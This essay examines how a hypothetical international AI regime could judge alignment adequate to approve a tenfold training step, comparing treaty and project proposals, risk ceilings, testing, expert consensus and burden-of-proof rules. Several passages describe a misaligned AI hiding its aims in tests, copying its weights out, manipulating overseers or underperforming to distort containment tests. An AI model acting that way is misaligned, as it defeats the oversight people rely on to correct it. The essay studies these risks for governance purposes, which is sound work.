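# How an International AI Regime Could Decide That Alignment Is Adequate to Scale Further

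## The decision and who might make it

An international AI regime consists of a treaty governing the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and the member states and institutions behind it. No such regime exists as of December 2026. Several researchers have drafted one, and under each draft, someone must eventually decide whether the people in charge control their present systems well enough to build a more capable one. That decision depends largely on alignment. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its overseers intend, even when nobody is watching or testing it.

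The regime approves or refuses each scaling step, which is the training of a system meant to be clearly more capable than any the regime has built. In training, computers adjust a model's weights, the many billions of numbers inside it, until the model performs well on huge amounts of text and practice tasks. Developers usually get a more capable model by using more computing power, or compute, in training. They measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

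Compute is a rough guide to capability, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, therefore prefers "effective compute", which also counts gains in algorithms. Under their own safety rules, as of that 2025 review, AI companies were to run new tests after fairly small increases in effective compute: a doubling at OpenAI, a factor of four at Anthropic, and a factor of six at Google DeepMind. A tenfold step is more than three doublings, so it is large by the industry's own standards.

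### Why a mistake might be permanent

Engineers usually learn from failure. When an aircraft proves faulty, the airline grounds it and the maker corrects the design. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that AI developers can rely on this method, since losing control of systems more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. The argument is that a system whose aims differ from its overseers' has a reason to hide the difference for as long as they can still correct it. If it can tell a test from real use, it can behave well in the test. Once it is capable enough, it could copy its weights to computers outside the developer's control, speed up AI research until people can no longer follow it, or manipulate the staff who oversee it. Any of these makes correction harder. People can still withdraw an unaligned system of modest ability, but past some point they can no longer retrain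 a more capable one or switch it off.

How likely this is remains in dispute. In a passage that Hastings-Woodhouse quotes, Anthropic said that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, is far more pessimistic. MIRI opens the *Summary* of its draft treaty by naming catastrophe as the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A regime has reason to treat the step with care even if it doesn't share MIRI's view, because nobody can yet rule out that making advanced AI safe is extremely hard or impossible, and an error in that case could not be undone.

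The same argument explains why approval to train differs from approval to release. Governments are used to licensing products just before they reach customers, which is early enough for most products, but an AI model can do damage before it is released. Thieves could steal the weights of a model that only the developer's staff use, the staff could misuse it, and a sufficiently powerful model might escape before its training is complete. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, recounts that in the summer of 2026 AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. The incident was nothing like a permanent loss of control, but it happened during a test, and a rule that applies only at release may come too late to prevent harm at that stage.

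The two decisions also rest on different evidence. Examiners ruling on a release can test the finished model for months, while those ruling on a training run have a plan, some forecasts and the behaviour of earlier, weaker models. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities have surprised even the developers, and that the link between compute and performance is poorly understood. Aguirre wants companies to hold licences both before development and before release.

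### Builders and regulators

A regime may build frontier AI itself, as a joint project, or it may only regulate developers by licensing or forbidding their training runs. Under a licensing agreement, a company applies and a public body decides. In a joint project, the organisation that wants the new model also decides whether to approve it, which creates a conflict of interest.

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium of states that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Nine founding states would hire companies to build AGI, vote largely by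 their share of the investment, and ban frontier training outside the project unless the project consents.

MIRI's governance team published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China, joined later by other countries, would forbid large training runs, gather AI chips in monitored facilities and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). A council of the two powers would act by consensus, and a technical body under it could permit narrow exceptions, for instance for medicine or safety research.

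*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, presents its recommendation through a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Existing companies keep training AI under a capability ceiling, in data centres that both governments monitor, and their research is open to view. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, the two governments raise the ceiling together and pause for some years at about the level of the best human minds.

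Hastings-Woodhouse's centralised project is a US national one, but an international project could borrow its board of technical experts with power to refuse, its written safety arguments at set points in a model's development, and its right for junior staff to stop a run.

The four designs differ enormously in how much training they would allow. The table sets their limits beside some existing markers.

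| Training compute (FLOP) | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins under MIRI's draft |
| 10^23 | MIRI's draft forbids post-training (the later stage that refines a trained model) above this |
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft forbids all training above this |
| 10^25 | About 30 models had passed this by 2025, GPT-4 first, according to an estimate MIRI cites |
| 10^26 | Developers had to notify the US government of planned runs above this, until January 2025 |
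| 10^27 | Members need permission from MacAskill's project to train above this |

MIRI's ceiling is a thousand times lower than the threshold at which MacAskill's project would start asking its members questions, and well below the scale of models companies had already trained by 2025. Plan A is not in the table because its ceiling applies to capability.

MacAskill's main argument for a joint project is that a monopoly buys time. With no competitor close behind, the developers could slow down at the dangerous moments, and he thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Compared with a project run by the United States alone, he expects an international one to be more legitimate and less likely to end in one country's dictatorship, but also more bureaucratic and harder to keep secure. Compared with regulated private companies, it promises less racing and better protection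 against theft, at the risk of concentrated power and less innovation. A project under the United Nations would have more legitimacy still and a better chance of including China, but he judges it less feasible and prone to stalemate in the Security Council. He holds all this tentatively, and he is right to. A project that leaves China outside may find that it has a rival after all, and then much of the breathing space is gone. (His plan invites China to join, though not as a founder.)

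A more basic disagreement is whether to scale at all. Kokotajlo's group has some sympathy for a long and complete halt, which it calls "Plan S". According to the passages collected in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the choice between Plan S and Plan A depends on whether the deal would last and whether more capable AI, early in the deal, would improve safety more than it adds danger. Astral Codex Ten gives the reasons for impatience. Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades and then lapsed, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors might miss about 1.5 per cent of the world's AI chips, enough for a secret project to become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Training also gets cheaper each year, until a few scattered machines are enough and inspectors cannot find them.

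These are estimates about a treaty nobody has signed, and MIRI's draft addresses some of the problems they describe by limiting research and tightly controlling chip supply. They do show that halting has drawbacks. A halt also leaves a decision to make about scaling. Under MIRI's draft, that decision is when to raise the thresholds, which the technical body may revise unless the council objects.

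Of the four, Plan A describes the politics in the most detail, but it still says little about how the governments would reach a verdict. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this its chief criticism. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company comes close in 2031 to building AI that keeps learning on the job. Such AI would be worth a great deal of money, but it would undermine safety checks done before release, because a model could gain new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators see no problem, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree to one. In general, practices in the scenario are banned when they look unsafe to "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)".

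The critic objects that agreements exist to narrow this kind of bargaining, and that governments will hesitate to give each other power over their economies without knowing how disputes will be resolved. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and considers even the loose version a clear improvement on the present race. That may well be true, but the procedure is still unwritten.

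MacAskill's draft treaty has a similar but smaller gap. It requires more than an ordinary majority for a list of major decisions, including when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but the list doesn't include when to start a training run. The members would handle that under a "responsible scaling policy" that they have yet to agree on.

### The position in December 2026

Governments have so far accepted nothing as strong as any of these designs. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies agree to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to test them, and have a committee of each company's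 board read the results. These commitments are voluntary, though *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Counts of its signatories vary because the list stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down during training and internal use, but they would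 control those mechanisms themselves. They accept outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the safety standards they agree to follow are those of national authorities. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) points out that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the United Nations that AI must stay under human control. In the same week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and, as Aguirre notes, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year". His request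 did not include treaty text.

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the newsletter Transformer compared in "The strongest AI bills yet" in December 2026. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow. None is law, and each would empower an American regulator.

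No international body can refuse a training run today, and the most powerful government opposes creating one. MacAskill and MIRI both know this and give much the same reason for drafting plans anyway. They argue that a crisis can change what is politically possible very quickly, and that leaders will then turn to whatever plan already exists. A procedure for approving or refusing a scaling step is hard to improvise during a crisis.

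### Nine states and a tenfold step

Suppose MacAskill's nine proposed founding members (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) run a joint project and have forbidden frontier training elsewhere on their territory. Their last model took 10^27 FLOP to train and now helps with research inside the project. The developers ask for permission to train its successor with ten times as much compute, 10^28 FLOP. The successor does not exist yet, so nobody can test it.

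The nine can make a false approval, which allows a scaling step that is in fact unsafe, or a false refusal, which blocks one that is in fact safe. A false approval might be beyond repair. A false refusal delays whatever good the new model would have done, and if the members are already restless it may cost the project some of them. Before they answer the developers, the nine have to settle the following:

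1. What must they know about alignment before the run may begin? This test is the adequacy standard.
2. Who has to make the case, and how strong must the evidence be? The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how much of it is enough.
3. What form should the argument take? Hastings-Woodhouse asks for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.
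4. Who judges the argument? It could be a review board of technical experts separate from the developers, or the states' own delegates.
5. How do the nine vote? A bare majority might do, or they might require a supermajority such as two thirds, or give some members a veto.
6. How can anyone outside the project check the verdict, and who can reverse it once the run has started? Permission may cover the whole run, or only the stretch up to the next checkpoint, where the project has to stop until it obtains fresh approval.

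## What counts as adequate alignment

The nine states must first agree on what counts as adequate alignment for the run at 10^28 FLOP. They could set a maximum probability of catastrophe, draw up a list of tests, require a certain level of scientific understanding, or wait until experts agree. They could also combine these standards, but each can fail in a different way, so it helps to consider them separately.

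### A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe

Nuclear regulators already work with numerical limits. Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Engineers turn this into working targets of less than about one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation and less than one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draw on precedents like these in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the paper that contains MIRI's draft. They argue that governments cannot consistently accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction when they take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less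 likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

The best-known ceiling on the risk of a global catastrophe comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton. She reported that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of its destroying the earth had come out above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, later denied that there had ever been such a chance, saying the physicists had shown that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller supports him on the method. It compares how fast burning nitrogen would produce energy with how fast it would lose it, and finds that the losses are greater. The three-in-a-million figure may therefore be only Buck's way of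 expressing Compton's confidence that the bomb was safe to build.

Reactor targets have a firmer meaning because they can be checked against operating records. At least five commercial reactor cores have melted (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl, three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, which is more often than the American target would allow. Scaling steps have no comparable record, and no one could compile one after human extinction.

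The nine would therefore have to rely on judgement, and judgements differ widely. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, at 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25 per cent. Those figures cover the whole future of AI, but the nine need an estimate for a single run. Suppose each member nominates an expert. Three of the experts put the chance that this run ends in catastrophe at 1 in 10, three at 1 in 1,000 and three at 1 in 100,000. The median is 1 in 1,000, and the average is about 1 in 30. Under a ceiling of 1 in 100, the run would pass if the nine used the median and fail if they used the average.

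The average is the natural choice if the nine think each expert equally likely to be right. But it comes close to giving the most worried expert a veto. Under a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, a single estimate of 1 in 10 brings the average to 1 in 90, more than a hundred times the limit, even if the other eight estimates are zero.

Another weakness of very low figures is that the calculation behind them may be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose the developers calculate a risk of 3 in a million, but the nine think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 10 if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk, about thirty times the calculated figure.

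A risk ceiling is still worth having, because it makes officials say how much risk they are accepting on other people's behalf. It can also rule out plans that even their advocates admit are high-risk. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if the world follows Plan A, which is far more risk than a nuclear regulator would accept from a reactor. Kokotajlo accepts it because he thinks every alternative is worse, but a fixed ceiling doesn't take the risks of the alternatives into account.

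### A list of tests

The nine could avoid probabilities and instead list requirements a model must meet. For example, it must not sabotage its overseers' work when it believes it is unobserved, and a team of skilled attackers must fail to steal its weights. PauseAI, a campaign group, takes this approach to release. It would allow deployment only of models without dangerous capabilities, and it also wants oversight during training. With a list, developers know what they are aiming for, and a delegate with no technical training can see whether the model passed.

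A list works better for deciding whether to release a model than for deciding whether to scale further. When deciding whether to scale, the nine can test only the new model's predecessor, so they also need an argument that the results will carry over to the new model.

Even for the predecessor, testers need many trials to show that a model meets a strict ceiling. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. That probability falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For Compton's three in a million, they would need about a million.

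All of this assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Kokotajlo doubts this because a misaligned model may be hiding its aims, in which case a million clean trials would be very little evidence that it is aligned.

Containment tests are less exposed to this problem because they don't require anyone to judge the model's intentions. Astral Codex Ten describes how Plan A would use them. The data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor each model, while people and AIs acting as a hostile model kept attacking the defences. Researchers would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, under tight control, to measure how well they can hack and manipulate. A model could still distort the results by underperforming, but if an attacker did get out, that would show the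 defences can be beaten.

### Scientific understanding

The physicists could not run trials, so their confidence about the atmosphere rested on knowing how nitrogen burns. A regime could require the same kind of knowledge about AI, approving a step only when researchers can explain why the current system behaves as it does and predict what its successor will do. Scher and colleagues think the field is far from this. Researchers can sometimes find features in a model's weights that correspond to particular inputs or outputs, but in 2025 nobody could say with any certainty why a model had made a given choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Applied strictly, this standard would have stopped the industry years ago, because GPT-4's developers did not understand that model in this way either.

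The nine would therefore have to choose a degree of understanding and find a way to measure it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a method that examines the decision-maker. They worry that hurried teams now produce safety documents with the help of AI, so a polished document no longer proves that anyone understands it. The decision-maker signs a statement covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why she faces this decision rather than another. For each, she should be able to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. Predicting, for instance, means telling a questioner how the argument would change if one piece of evidence proved weak.

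She also keeps a list of what she does not understand and notes whether her decision depends on each item. If it does, she has to learn what she is missing, justify her trust in someone who understands it, or decline to decide.

A team of four tried the method for twelve weeks on a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. The company wanted a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to help write its software. The team found that it could not make a safety case for the plan as first proposed. It then widened the system under study to include more controls, and narrowed the decision to whether the company should invest in controls and evidence that might support deployment later. The result is useful, but the team was testing its own method. It also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but has not yet given them to anyone.

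Prediction would be the hardest part for the nine. A delegate would have to say what the model at 10^28 FLOP will be able to do that the present one cannot, and what finding would change the delegate's mind. Most delegates would rely on their scientific advisers, who would rely on the developers, and Barrett and colleagues leave open how anyone could justify that chain of trust. A delegate might also pass every test by understanding that nobody can predict the new model. The method would then have worked, but the right decision might be to refuse the developers permission to scale. The nine would therefore need one requirement for what the delegates understand and another for the science itself.

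### Agreement among experts

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, leaves the judgement to scientists and the public. Its more than 71,000 signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The two-line text does not specify whose agreement would make a consensus or how much agreement is needed. A treaty that used the same words would have to specify both.

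Every obvious group of experts has a drawback. Many people publish at the main AI conferences, but most of them do not work on alignment. Alignment researchers know the problem best, but some entered the field because they were already worried, and others are paid by the developers. The project's staff have worked with the unreleased model, but their careers depend on what comes next.

A 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite provides figures for testing the required share. Of the respondents, drawn from top AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task, and 62 per cent put the chance lower. Had the nine asked this group whether the risk was below 10 per cent, a bare-majority rule would have produced a yes and a two-thirds rule would have narrowly produced a no. But the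 yes would mean little, because a respondent who expects a 5 per cent chance of extinction counts towards it. The wording of the question matters at least as much as the share. Even 90 per cent agreement is compatible with substantial risk. If the dissenting tenth put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10, the group's average estimate is at least 1 in 100.

A member in a hurry could manufacture a consensus without lying. It could choose experts after learning their views, ask a question so narrow that the sceptics have to agree, brief everyone from a single summary, or have the most senior people speak first. Barrett and colleagues list warning signs that fit these cases: officials may acknowledge doubts one by one but omit them from the overall verdict, play down dissenting views, or make an argument work by quietly narrowing the system it covers.

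The nine could make this harder by settling the pool and the question before the developers apply, collecting each estimate privately before any discussion, and publishing the full spread of answers with the dissenters' reasons. The rules for joining the pool should depend on expertise, not opinions, because a member that wanted to block every step could also fill the pool with people who think any further training is fatal.

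Voters cannot tell whether a model is aligned, but they are entitled to refuse a risk that experts consider small. In its press release *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute complains that companies are proceeding without broad public consent, and PauseAI wants strong democratic control even over AI that is known to be safe. Signatures are a poor measure of consent because signatories select themselves. Parliamentary votes or repeated surveys would be better, although fewer than one in ten of the world's people live in the nine founding states, and a catastrophe would also affect people outside them.

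### Adequate for which decision

The *Statement* concerns superintelligence, while the nine are considering a tenfold increase in compute. An AI could be safe enough to build under guard but far from safe enough to put in charge of anything.

In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, the AIs of the mid-2030s match the best human minds, and present alignment methods might more or less work on them. The plan doesn't count on that. Its safety case for those models rests mainly on control, which means keeping an AI where it can do little harm even if its aims are wrong. Control would fail against a superintelligence, so building one would require alignment that holds without containment.

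*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough working notes by two of Plan A's authors, defines two levels of capability. "Max-C" is the most capable AI that control can contain without an excessive burden. "Min-H" is the least capable AI that could take over managing AI development from people if it were also aligned. A model can reach either level while being thoroughly misaligned. The notes recommend that developers normally stop raising general capability at Min-H and work on making those models trustworthy. People should hand over this work only to AIs that are aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all three respects.

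The paper assumes a single company with a lead of one to twelve months, and it accepts large risks because the company has so little time. It adds that a project with a long lead could pause earlier, and MacAskill hopes his joint project would have such a lead.

| Decision | What has to be true | If alignment is worse than people thought |
|---|---|---|
| One more scaling step, below Max-C | Containment holds even if the new model is hostile | Overseers can still retrain or withdraw the model |
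| Handing control to AIs of top human ability | The AIs stay trustworthy without human checks, and so do the successors they build | People may be unable to take control back |
| Building superintelligence | Alignment holds in a system that nobody can contain | No known remedy |

The last two rows follow the order in Plan A, where people give AIs the final say over such things as nuclear weapons before anyone builds superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten treats giving AIs that authority as the lower bar, because it is easier to prove that an alignment method works on minds of roughly human ability than on superintelligence.

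The nine could thus reasonably approve the run at 10^28 FLOP with imperfect alignment if they had good reason to expect a model well below Max-C. But they could use the same reasoning to approve the next run. Ten steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, carry a combined risk of about 1 in 100, and the regime could approve all ten without any application mentioning superintelligence. To prevent this drift, the regime would have to set a level of capability above which containment no longer counts as a reason to approve. It would also need a wide margin below that level because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities.

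### Whether to fix the criteria in advance

MIRI's draft comes with only a sketch of what would end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest a strong alignment field that has been solving problems for years, settled agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They say the details are open to debate.

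Critics object that this provides no way to end the halt. Defenders of the draft reply that it creates a body that can change the rules, using its judgement once researchers bring it credible safety cases. They think anything more specific would be a pretence, and that the people who eventually decide will know far more than anyone does now.

Advocates of Plan A answer that it is already possible to say something about which safety cases could work, and they think control-based arguments can be good enough for the next stage. They also doubt that a halt on MIRI's terms would produce the evidence needed to lift it, because it would slow alignment research too. The regime often broke down in their war games of such agreements, and they would rather decide now how it should end.

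In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, and AI reaches the level of top experts in about 2035. The two governments pause at that level while very large numbers of these AIs work on alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that three months would be nowhere near enough for this work, and that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. With a billion trustworthy AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people, he thinks a few years could plausibly be enough. The governments can extend the pause indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved, so 2040 is an estimate and doesn't commit them to scaling then.

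A pause that long creates a danger of its own because the world would go on building AI chips throughout, as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The critique uses an estimate from Plan A's authors that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times faster. Four tenfold increases would therefore make it 5^4, or roughly 600, times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2040, a process that would once have taken a year might take less than a day. Plan A would have the new data centres destroyed if the agreement fails, so much depends on whether governments would really do it.

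MIRI's supporters and Plan A differ mainly over how to reach superintelligence, and their disagreement about the end point is smaller than it looks. MIRI's supporters expect humanity to build it eventually, and Plan A would have humanity wait as long as alignment requires. One of Plan A's authors, replying to a comment on the announcement of *AI 2040*, called the long halt of Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

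Each side is right about part of the criteria. MIRI's defenders are right that nobody can yet write the tests or the theory that a model in 2035 ought to satisfy, and a bad list might oblige the regime to approve something its members could see was dangerous. But other parts of the standard don't depend on future science. The nine could agree today on who belongs in the pool of experts, what question to put to them, how to combine their estimates, and at what point containment is no longer a sufficient argument. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the regime to set clear risk thresholds beforehand and continuously reassess how hard alignment is proving to be. The regime could do both if it revised its thresholds between scaling steps but not while an application was pending. The nine would then have to finish the standard for 10^28 FLOP before the developers asked to start the run.

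## Who must prove what when no rival forces the pace

Suppose the nine have settled their standard for the run at 10^28 FLOP. The developers apply, and the predecessor has passed its tests, but the tests were few and several advisers still expect trouble. The outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, how high the standard of proof is, and what happens by default if nobody reaches a decision, perhaps because a vote ties or a deadline passes.

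A badly chosen default can undo a sensible burden of proof. Under a 1938 American law, drug makers had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. Congress reversed the default in 1962, and drug makers now need FDA approval before they can sell a new drug.

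Congress demanded less proof from the chemical industry. Under a 1976 law, a company gave the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days' notice of a new chemical and could begin production if the agency did nothing. To restrict a chemical already in use, the agency had to show that the risk was unreasonable, and in 1991 a federal court threw out most of its asbestos ban for insufficient evidence. The European Union moved the burden of proof to industry in 2006, and in 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a finding on each new chemical before production starts.

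The standard of proof should reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a false approval is *k* times as bad as a false refusal, and the nine think the run is safe with probability *s*. Approving has an expected loss of *k*(1 − *s*) and refusing has an expected loss of *s*, so approval is better only if *s* exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 9, the nine need to be more than 90 per cent sure, and if it is 999, more than 99.9 per cent. A rival lowers *k* because, if somebody else will build an equally dangerous model next month, a refusal prevents little of the harm. Weaker evidence can then justify going ahead.

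AI companies have written rules of this kind for themselves. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs the training and release of more capable models, Anthropic took on the burden of making an "affirmative case" that a model was well short of certain dangerous abilities. Without that case, it would treat the model as having them and apply stricter safeguards. If it could not show that the safeguards were adequate, it would restrict release and further scaling. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that there might be a long period in which a model was not demonstrably dangerous but the company still could not rule the danger out. The stricter safeguards would apply during that period too.

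### The argument for a heavy burden

A joint project has more reason than a company to adopt such a default. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the project does not build the next model this year, nobody else will.
2. A false approval may be permanent, but the nine can correct a false refusal next year.
3. Waiting lets researchers make the next model safer, or at least learn more about it.
4. A year's delay costs little.
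5. The developers should therefore have to prove their case to a high standard, and the run should not go ahead unless they do.

The premise that no rival forces the pace is probably true for a while. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, examined it in an essay on what he calls capability restraint. Because frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, he thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He is much less confident about decades. The nine would also need China's cooperation, or another way to be sure what China was doing.

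The argument that a mistaken approval cannot be undone is strong for superintelligence and weaker for a model that the project can still contain. A refusal is not entirely reversible either. Some people will die during the extra year whom better medicine from the model could have saved, and an institution that has refused once may find it easier to refuse again. The asymmetry is still large, because people can change their minds after a mistaken refusal.

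Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI is not fixed, because it depends on how carefully developers train their models, look inside them and hold them back. The timing of the wait also matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that safety research makes moderate progress while researchers have only precursors to study. Once they have the real system, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then a gradual slowdown until little is left to gain. He therefore advises reaching the capability quickly and pausing before deploying it.

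Bostrom's advice supports approving the training run and saving the heavy burden of proof for release only where the nine have good reason to expect that containment will hold during training. His models put the risk from AI at the moment of launch. If an AI could escape or sabotage its overseers' work while still in training, hurrying to build it would bring the danger forward as well.

Bostrom also models the value of testing. He supposes that a system's risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. A system with risk *r* fails each test with probability *r*, so one pass makes the higher risks less likely and lowers the average to about 20 per cent. Three passes lower it to about 9 per cent, even without any safety improvements between tests. Such tests separate terrible systems from passable ones quite well, but they can't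 reliably distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20. The best plan is therefore to set a rule for responding to results, because a date chosen in advance can't take them into account.

### A model of waiting

The remaining premise, that delay is cheap, needs numbers. Let *p*0 be the probability of catastrophe if the nine go ahead now, and *p*T the probability if they wait *T* years. Let *d* be the yearly chance that waiting itself loses the prize, meaning the benefits of safe advanced AI. The chances of success are:

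- going now: 1 − *p*0
- waiting *T* years: (1 − *p*T)(1 − *d*)^*T*

Suppose a year of research would cut the risk of failure from 10 per cent (*p*0) to 8 per cent (*p*1), but waiting that year carries its own risk of failure, *d*. Scaling now succeeds with probability 0.900. If *d* is 1 per cent, waiting succeeds with probability 0.92 × 0.99, or 0.911, so the nine should wait. If *d* is 3 per cent, waiting succeeds with probability 0.92 × 0.97, or 0.892, so they should scale now. The break-even value of *d* is (*p*0 − *p*1)/(1 − *p*1), or about 2.2 per cent.

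The nine can ask the same question again a year later. If research keeps removing a fifth of the remaining risk each year, each year of waiting removes less risk than the one before, and eventually another year of waiting is no longer worthwhile. The table shows when this happens for different values of *d*.

| Yearly chance that waiting loses the prize | Best wait | Risk on going ahead | Overall chance of success |
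|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 10% | 0.900 |
| 2% | 1 year | 8% | 0.902 |
| 1% | 4 years | 4.1% | 0.921 |
| 0.5% | 7 years | 2.1% | 0.945 |
| 0.1% | 14 years | 0.4% | 0.982 |

The acceptable risk is an output of this model. It falls from 10 per cent to 0.4 per cent as waiting becomes safer, although the technology and the research are the same in every row. A project with no rival therefore needs a far stricter ceiling than a company in a close race, and would be reckless to adopt the company's.

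Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses the same trade-off. In continuous time, its rule is to go ahead once the chance of a safe outcome is growing, in proportional terms, no faster than background danger reduces it. The essay found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk, which is a reason to ask whose interests the developers are weighing.

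A rival raises *d*, because it may build superintelligence first, with worse results. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if yours builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the other does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk by ten percentage points if the other country is going to rush anyway, but raises it by forty if the other would hold back. Each side does best to copy the other, and mutual restraint can last if each expects the other to hold back. This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. But a government that assumes its rival will rush may rush too, and prompt a rival that would have held back to do the same.

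### What makes waiting costly without a rival

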